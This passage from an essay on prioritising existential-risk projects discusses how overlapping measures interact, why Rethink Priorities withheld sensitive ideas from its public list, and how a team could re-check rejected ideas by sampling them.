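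Measures in a package can also overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, safer research would halve the chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and monitoring would halve the chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point. Someone who ranks options separately and takes the top ten will overestimate their combined effect.

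A cost-benefit ranking can differ from a ranking by existential risk. Refuges rank low on cost-benefit grounds because they would save few of the people alive today, even if their occupants could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley suggest also counting what citizens would pay for such projects on moral grounds. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year. Measures against nuclear war rank higher, since Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by such a war.

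### Options kept off public lists

Rethink Priorities left out some of the ideas it considered most promising because they were confidential, sensitive or especially risky. One of the main arguments for withholding an option is that describing it could help an attacker, for example by revealing the weakness it is meant to fix. The organisers of the 2022 persuasion tournament had a similar worry. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they kept a question about pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about engineered and natural ones in a separate survey. Those estimates therefore weren't debated in the tournament.

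The second argument is that some actions do harm if the wrong people attempt them. Rethink Priorities thought that extra organisations could easily make it harder for AI companies to coordinate, and that a clumsy campaign for AI policy could damage the reputation of everyone working on safety. For four of the twenty projects it did publish, it advised that only a few well-placed people should take part.

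The danger of publishing a harmful idea grows with the number of readers. If each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of mistaking the idea for a good one and acting on it, the chance that at least one group acts is 65%. But groups can also think of the idea by themselves, so Turchin's practice of listing bad plans as bad is better than leaving them out when the idea is obvious and describing it would not help an attacker.

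Withholding an idea also shields it from criticism, because fewer people can notice if its score is inflated. This matters most for the riskiest projects, where a mistake could do the most damage. Readers of Rethink Priorities' list can't tell how many of the ideas missing from the final twenty failed the half-hour review and how many passed but were too sensitive to publish. They also can't tell whether the public top five would have been the top five of the full list.

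Compilers can reduce this drawback without publishing the ideas. They could state how many options they withheld for each hazard and why, as long as the numbers don't reveal anything sensitive. They could also show the full list to a reviewer who doesn't share their funders or views, and set a date to reconsider each decision. The restricted database of AI policies partly did this by giving approved outsiders access.

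### Looking again at rejected ideas

In Rethink Priorities' process, the half-hour reviews were the best chance to correct earlier errors, and the specialists could correct some others. Reducing the results to a top five hid the uncertainty in the scores, though the 40% estimate partly made up for this. Leaving out sensitive projects may have been justified, but it didn't correct any errors of judgement. None of these later steps was designed to recover good ideas from the roughly 270 that missed the top 30.

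The team could check its first cut by reviewing a random sample of the 270 rejected ideas. Reviewing 20 of them for half an hour each would take ten hours. If two were good enough for the top 30, there would probably be about 27 such ideas among the 270, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The team would then have good reason to score the whole list again. If none of the 20 were good enough, it could be more confident in the first cut.

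Some errors show up only after a project has been funded. Two projects on Rethink Priorities' list are meant to find them, one by evaluating past grants and the other by having critics test influential research. Grant-makers already review some of their decisions internally, but independent evaluators could publish more of what they find. The evaluators' work would be much easier if funders wrote down at the start what they expected each project to achieve, and by when.
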